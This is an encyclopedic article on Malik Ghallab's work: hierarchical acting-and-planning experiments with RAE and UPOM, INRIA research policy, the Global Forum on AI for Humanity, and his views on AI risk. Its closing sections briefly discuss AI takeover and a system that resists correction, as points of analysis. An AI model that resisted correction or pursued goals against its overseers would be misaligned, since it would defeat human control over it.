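In *Integrating Acting, Planning, and Learning in Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020), Patra, Mason and colleagues tested the system in four simulated domains. Robots had a different task in each: fetching objects whose locations they did not know, exploring partly known terrain, moving objects through doors (some of which another robot had to hold open), and search and rescue. The researchers ran 50 random problems per domain, 20 times each, with 1,000 rollouts per decision. They compared UPOM with RAEplan and with purely reactive RAE, which uses no planner.

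RAE with UPOM was more efficient than either reactive RAE or RAEplan in all four domains, with 95% confidence. It also succeeded more often than reactive RAE, with 95% confidence in fetching and in search and rescue, but only 85% in the other two domains. Its success was about the same as RAEplan's in search and rescue and better elsewhere, and it ran more than twice as fast. The researchers plotted efficiency and success in charts and summarised the differences as confidence levels, which don't measure how much UPOM helped.

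With the learned utility estimates, UPOM needed only 50 short rollouts per decision and about 88% less computation. It was still more efficient than reactive RAE and RAEplan, with 95% confidence in three domains and 90% in fetching.

The longer article, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, added a fifth domain, a warehouse where robots pack orders, and ran each problem 50 times. Five rollouts per decision brought most of the gain in efficiency and sharply reduced retries. The success ratio rose more gradually, up to 250 rollouts, and rose most in domains where a bad choice could leave a robot stuck.

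More rollouts did not always help. In the warehouse, both measures fell slightly at 250 rollouts. Patra and colleagues suspected that concurrent tasks were interfering with one another, and tests with one task at a time supported this. RAE has no built-in way to coordinate concurrent tasks, so the methods have to do it.

These experiments are good evidence that looking ahead beats a fixed order of methods, but weaker evidence for abandoning descriptive models, since both baselines also came from the RAE project. The researchers did not test a conventional planner that replans after failures, because they thought a fair comparison would be very difficult. They also made planning easier than it would be on a real robot by giving the planner the same state description as the simulated world.

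### On a physical robot

RAE and UPOM first ran on a physical robot in a study by Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2025), *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot*. Most of the team worked at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Osnabrück University, and Ghallab, Nau and Traverso were co-authors. The robot, Mobipick, has a wheeled base and an arm with a camera. It had to find four objects on two tables, without knowing in advance where each object was, and take them to a third table. It could use a box to carry several objects at once.

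Lima and colleagues gave each object a value and made it worth more if the robot delivered it early. They also changed the rules so that a rollout that failed partway kept the value of the objects already delivered, and RAE could retry a failed method a set number of times. UPOM used 100 rollouts per choice, which took about a second.

| Trial | Objects delivered | Utility | Planning time | Acting time |
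|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box available | 4 of 4 | 47.45 | 42 s | 500 s |
| No box | 4 of 4 | 32.09 | 41 s | 549 s |
| Objects spread out | 2 of 4 | 27.69 | 22 s | 359 s |
| Arm failure | 3 of 4 | 27.49 | not given | 396 s |
| Navigation failure | 3 of 4 | 35.83 | 29 s | 453 s |
| Perception failure | 3 of 4 | 32.73 | 29 s | 425 s |

The box had no value of its own, but the robot used it because, in the rollouts, carrying objects together brought them in sooner. In the navigation trial, the robot failed three times to reach a table, went to another, and later returned to collect objects from the first. RAE is designed for this kind of recovery. When a cable caught on the arm and triggered the emergency stop, RAE also kept retrying, but the robot could not continue until an operator stepped in.

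The robot delivered 19 of 24 objects overall and failed to see at least four of the other five. RAE can't retry a task for an object the robot hasn't seen, and Lima and colleagues say that solving this would need a different way of modelling. UPOM was also little help at the start of each trial. Looking around earned no utility, so the early rollouts all scored zero and RAE fell back on any method it had not tried.

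Each row is a single trial and the study tested no other system for comparison, so it shows that the approach can work on a real robot but gives no reliable success rate. The 49-second difference between the first two trials, for instance, could be partly chance.

### Who writes the methods

The most obvious objection to the approach is that people still have to write RAE's methods by hand. On Mobipick, they also had to supply a simulated version of every low-level routine, with estimated costs and probabilities, and a way to detect whether the routine had succeeded. The authors had criticised the use of two models partly because of the work involved, but the simulator required some of the same work.

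Patra and colleagues answer that planning and learning make the methods easier to write, because an expert can list several ways of doing a task without working out when each one works best. In a prototype that used RAE and UPOM to help computer networks recover from attacks, development took one expert about three person-months, including time spent waiting for missing software features. They expected later projects to take much less time. They also think that rough probabilities, refined with experience, can replace a detailed simulator in most cases. Their learning procedures choose among existing methods but do not create new ones. They leave that problem to future work and suggest program synthesis and learning from human demonstrations.

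In their 2025 textbook, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso also consider whether large language models could write parts of the methods, with reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and reward, then refining these partial programs. They offer this as a research direction and report no test of it.

Ghallab and colleagues raise the idea at the end of a short chapter on language models, a subject they place outside the book's main focus. They describe planners as narrow but provably correct with respect to their models, and language models as broad but prone to error and unable to explain their answers reliably. But they think it unfair to compare the two on standard planning problems, where the planner receives a complete formal description. As a counterexample, they cite an early version of GPT-4 that gave a reasonable plan for stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and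 a nail, an informal request that no classical planner could start from.

They would rather combine language models with planners. A language model could translate an informal request into a formal problem for a planner to solve, or sketch a rough plan to guide the planner's search. They called this research promising but preliminary, but they were judging the models of 2024 and earlier, which newer ones have far surpassed.

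## Research policy: INRIA from 2007 to 2010 and responsible AI since 2019

Ghallab spent more than three and a half years in the general management of INRIA, where he dealt with research strategy and the institute's links to companies. His time there fell within the twelve years between his first two textbooks with Nau and Traverso.

Ghallab held his post at INRIA from January 2007 to August 2010, according to his own English biography on AMiner, which gives the title as "Executive Officer for Research and Technology". In a December 2007 supplement for INRIA's fortieth anniversary, Griset and colleagues give it as *délégué général à la recherche et au transfert pour l'innovation* (general delegate for research and transfer for innovation).

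According to the biography, he was responsible for five departments: research, technology development, transfer and innovation, European affairs, and international relations. INRIA had eight research centres, with about 4,000 scientists, doctoral students and staff in 200 groups. One of its five research areas covered robotics along with computer vision, perception, cognition and interaction, so most of the work he oversaw was outside his own field.

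### Seven priorities for 2008 to 2012

In the anniversary supplement, Ghallab presented seven priorities for INRIA's next strategic plan. He began by observing that computing had changed how scientists and engineers work. Researchers in biology or geophysics now relied on it to understand complex systems, and engineers modelled an object's sensors, data processing and interaction with people as well as its shape. Four of the priorities were INRIA's core skills, and the other three were fields in which to apply them.

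| Priority | Aim |
|---|---|
| Modelling | Efficient models and algorithms for complex systems, combining several scales and several kinds of mathematics |
| Programming | Reliable software, on which safety and security depend |
| Communicating | A redesigned internet, very large and widely distributed data, wireless technology |
| Interacting | Work with virtual worlds, or with robots in dangerous places, through sight, touch, gesture and speech |
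| Digital engineering | Better design of products, especially embedded systems (computers built into other machines) |
| Digital sciences | Computing as a tool for other sciences |
| Digital medicine | Models of a patient's anatomy and physiology, combined with medical imaging, for diagnosis and treatment |

Artificial intelligence is not on the list, and Ghallab did not use the term when he presented the list. Robots come up once, as an example of interaction.

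Ghallab spoke for the institute ("we have defined seven priorities"), and his part in choosing the priorities is undocumented. In the same supplement, Cosnard, the institute's head, also called one of them, software reliability, a priority. He complained that INRIA had worked on it for years while hardly any users outside banking and aeronautics took an interest.

The reasoning behind the list matches what Ghallab argued elsewhere under his own name. In an undated keynote at LIG, the Grenoble laboratory, he said that computational methods were changing the foundations of science and engineering. His engineering example was a complex system designed step by step from numerical models of its components. Engineers can simulate such a design and prove some of its properties before building the system.

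### Reforming technology transfer

Ghallab ended his presentation by saying that INRIA wanted to encourage technology transfer, the movement of research results into use, in all these fields. Bruno Sportisse, who ran the transfer and innovation department, described INRIA's efforts to do so in an interview with the institute's newsletter, INédit (2009). The department had begun to reorganise about a year earlier.

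INRIA planned to work with fewer large companies and to deal with each directly. French and European grant programmes were drawing companies into projects with many partners. Sportisse thought these projects fragmented INRIA's relations with the companies and cost a lot to prepare and monitor. A direct partnership was meant to involve the whole institute, not just one team, and to give its researchers access to good scientific problems. INRIA was then setting up such a partnership on high-performance simulation with the electricity company EDF.

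The department's first difficulty with small firms was finding them, so it appointed five managers, each covering one market sector, to look for innovative ones and match them with research teams anywhere in the country. Sportisse also wanted to use the competitiveness clusters to meet local firms. Minalogic, the Grenoble cluster for smart miniature chips, had 74 small firms among its members, and 15 INRIA teams took part in its projects.

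However, belonging to a cluster did not guarantee work with small firms. In Multival, one of Minalogic's first projects, an INRIA team supplied software for checking the designs of multiprocessor computers. Its partners were the public research body CEA and two large companies, Bull and STMicroelectronics. The transfer was otherwise successful. Engineers from both companies came to work at INRIA's Grenoble centre, and Bull used the software on a design intended for a supercomputer. But the project had started in December 2006, a month before Ghallab arrived.

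A new scheme for small firms, the I-Lab, joined one firm and one INRIA team in a shared laboratory. A committee set up in January 2009 followed transfer projects of all kinds from an early stage and advised management on them. Sportisse wanted the choice of projects to depend more on market demand and less on the technology researchers happened to have.

The interview does not mention Ghallab. By his own account he was in charge of the department, so he presumably approved changes of this size, but there is no evidence that he proposed any of them.

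### A later audit

Two government inspectorates examined INRIA's transfer work some years later. *Audit de l'Institut national de recherche en informatique et en automatique (INRIA)* (Lartail, Kallenbach and colleagues, March 2018) concentrated on 2012 to 2016. The inspectors thought the schemes were well designed but the results disappointing.

INRIA earned about 5.7 million euros a year from research contracts with companies, less than 2.5% of its budget. France's telecommunications engineering schools earned 12.1 million euros from such contracts in 2016. About a tenth of INRIA's teams brought in more than half of its contract income. Of some 230 companies that signed contracts, only 18 signed three or more in the five years, and 16 of these were large groups. Small firms' share of contract income rose by about two percentage points, to 17.4% in 2015.

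The audit also explains how the I-Labs, by then renamed Innovation Labs, worked. The team and the firm agreed on a two- or three-year programme. INRIA provided development engineers, and the firm had to pay at least the extra cost to the institute, including the salaries of any engineers hired for the project. Lartail and colleagues date the scheme to 2010, although Sportisse was already describing it in May 2009. INRIA created 18 of these laboratories in seven years, far short of the five a year that it later promised the government. It was still advertising some of them after the firms had gone into liquidation. France's national research funding agency nevertheless copied the idea in 2013.

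Lartail and colleagues put part of the blame on how INRIA promoted researchers. Promotion depended mainly on scientific excellence, and work with companies can slow publication, so researchers who took transfer seriously risked falling behind. Reorganising the transfer department could not change these incentives. Lartail and colleagues also noted that the 2008 to 2012 plan did not explicitly discuss transfer until page 113, though it then described the actions in more detail than the following plan did.

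The audit is weak evidence about Ghallab's period. Its figures start more than a year after he left, and it has no earlier baseline. INRIA's accounts also understate what its teams did, because many teams include staff from CNRS and universities, which handle some of the contracts. The figures were also unreliable, because growth in income from direct contracts ranged from 11% to 44% depending on the source.

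### The Global Forum on AI for Humanity

In his interview in the 2007 supplement, Cosnard called for an independent national ethics committee for computing, like the one France already had for the life sciences. Ghallab's presentation a few pages later did not discuss ethics, but by 2019 ethics was the main subject of his work in research policy.

That year he and Bertrand Braunschweig, director of INRIA's research centre at Saclay, organised the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, held in Paris from 28 to 30 October. In *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, an interview that CNRS Le journal published for the event, Ghallab said that President Emmanuel Macron had announced the meeting a year earlier. About 450 people from 24 countries attended, most of them academics, and nearly 150 of them spoke. The organisers wanted engineers, natural scientists and social scientists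 to reach a consensus on responsible AI. One part of the programme covered using AI to improve health and education, reduce poverty and protect the environment, and the other covered understanding and limiting its risks.

Ghallab also described the forum as the launch pad for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a new international body that the G7 countries and others were negotiating. The forum's recommendations were meant to give GPAI's working groups their first agenda. The model for GPAI was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but Ghallab expected it to work differently, with a permanent secretariat supported by an organisation such as the OECD, a council of member countries, and a steering committee of experts and government representatives.

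GPAI started in June 2020, with its secretariat at the OECD, as he had expected. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI and kept the name. There is no documentation of how much of the forum's advice GPAI's working groups used.

The two organisers, Braunschweig and Ghallab, later edited *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021), a book on the forum's themes, and wrote its introduction together.

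### Ghallab's position in 2019

In a position paper the same year, Ghallab wrote that AI researchers usually advertise their good intentions in their publications and seldom investigate the risks. He divided these risks into three groups.

The first is safety, in systems such as autonomous vehicles, surgical devices and power networks. Few industries certify systems as strictly as aeronautics does. Ghallab wanted to extend verification and validation, the methods engineers use to establish that a system does what it should, to systems that use AI. These methods work well when the system's environment is closed and well understood. A robot in an open environment is much harder to verify, because its designers have to state their assumptions about its surroundings, and the robot has to detect when an assumption no longer holds and adapt. Systems that keep learning after deployment are harder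 still, because their behavior may change after engineers have verified it. He expected many systems to be deployed before researchers had solved these problems.

The second group covers individual users' security, privacy and ability to understand a system's advice. Ghallab pointed out that a "rational" recommendation is rational only relative to some criterion, which may not be the user's. He also saw a gap in privacy law, in that people can, at least in theory, refuse to hand over their own data but have little say over the models that companies build from everyone's combined data. He suggested data trusts, which would act as intermediaries between users and platforms and bargain on more equal terms.

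Here he argued that ethics guidelines and company commitments were useful but insufficient, and that the urgent needs were "more in regulations and public policies than in ethics". He reasoned that companies naturally pursue their own interests, including by harvesting profitable data on behaviour, as long as the law allows it.

The third group, social risks, includes bias, manipulation, threats to democracy, unemployment and weapons. One of his examples is pricing software that learns to maximise profit. Several such programs can push prices up as a cartel would, without any agreement between the companies that use them. He cited an OECD study of 21 countries in which 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation and another 20 to 25% at medium risk. He supported the open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and he thought controls like those on nuclear weapons would be unworkable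 because the same AI technology has civilian uses.

Societies need decades to build support for new rules, but technology develops faster. Ghallab proposed running social experiments before a technology is deployed, with AI researchers and social scientists working together. The proposal does not specify who would make companies wait for the results. In the *CNRS Le journal* interview, he was prepared to go further and apply the precautionary principle where necessary, as governments already do with other technologies.

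He was sceptical about building moral judgement into machines. He argued that engineers can specify and implement properties such as safety or respect for privacy, but that it is unclear what the specification of a weapon that resolves ethical choices would look like.

Ghallab mentioned the possibility of an AI takeover only briefly. In a list of public attitudes to AI, he included "unfounded fears about the 'singularity'" and the "currently improbable" prospect of machines with intentions, emotions or consciousness taking control of people. He gave no argument for these judgements. His wording also ties the danger to emotions and consciousness, but the usual argument for worrying about loss of control requires only a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal. That scenario is closer to his own concern about machines operating outside the conditions their designers had assumed, but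 he did not connect the two.

### The alignment seminar of 2026

In *The Alignment Problem in AI*, a seminar at LAAS-CNRS on 20 February, Ghallab (2026) asked how to guarantee that a machine behaves consistently with people's goals and values. According to the abstract, part of the problem is safety and security, as with any technical system, but AI makes these issues unusual because of how machines learn, the natural ways people interact with them, their advanced cognitive abilities and their "low controllability". The abstract also describes an open problem of ethical alignment, which autonomous AI agents have made more critical.

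Ghallab wrote little about controlling advanced AI in the 2019 paper, so the emphasis has changed. But he had already described verifying learning systems as a major research challenge and doubted that anyone could specify a moral machine.

The seminar abstract mentions neither takeover nor the singularity, so it does not retract what Ghallab wrote about takeover. It also does not define controllability. The word has an exact meaning in his work on planning, but in the seminar it might refer to anything from unpredictable answers to a system that resists correction. He could consistently believe that today's systems are hard to control and that a takeover is improbable, but it is not documented whether he still holds the second belief.

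### Present position and recent writing

No official record gives the date of Ghallab's return from INRIA to LAAS-CNRS. TMBI's *LAAS*, an undated list of the laboratory's researchers in a group called TMBI, lists him among the permanent staff as "DRCE", the exceptional class of research director, which is the highest at CNRS.

He turned 75 in January 2026, so he has very probably retired from his CNRS post. A retired research director who stays attached to a laboratory normally has emeritus status, but this is unconfirmed in his case. The LAAS-CNRS directory lists him in his team without a grade or an emeritus title. No current advisory role is documented there or elsewhere.

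He is still working. The directory lists two works from 2024, a report on the principles and challenges of GPT and large language models and a survey of research on AI and health. He had already worked on a topic close to biology in 2019, when he and three colleagues used heuristic search, the subject of his papers from the 1980s, to study how structural elements form in proteins. His 2026 essay is about what AI calls into question in education.

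The Académie des sciences, inscriptions et belles-lettres de Toulouse's *Colloque IA & Savoirs* (2026), a public meeting in Toulouse on how AI is changing research, also had education on its agenda. Ghallab was scheduled to open the meeting with a 15-minute introduction to AI for the sciences. The programme lists his affiliation as LAAS-CNRS.

The directory dates another essay, *Des valeurs en science : neutralité ou engagement ?* ("Values in science: neutrality or commitment?"), to 2027. Ghallab had taken a side on this question in 2019. He wrote that many researchers see their job as producing knowledge and leave its use to society, but that AI had become too fast-moving and too entangled with its applications for that view to hold.
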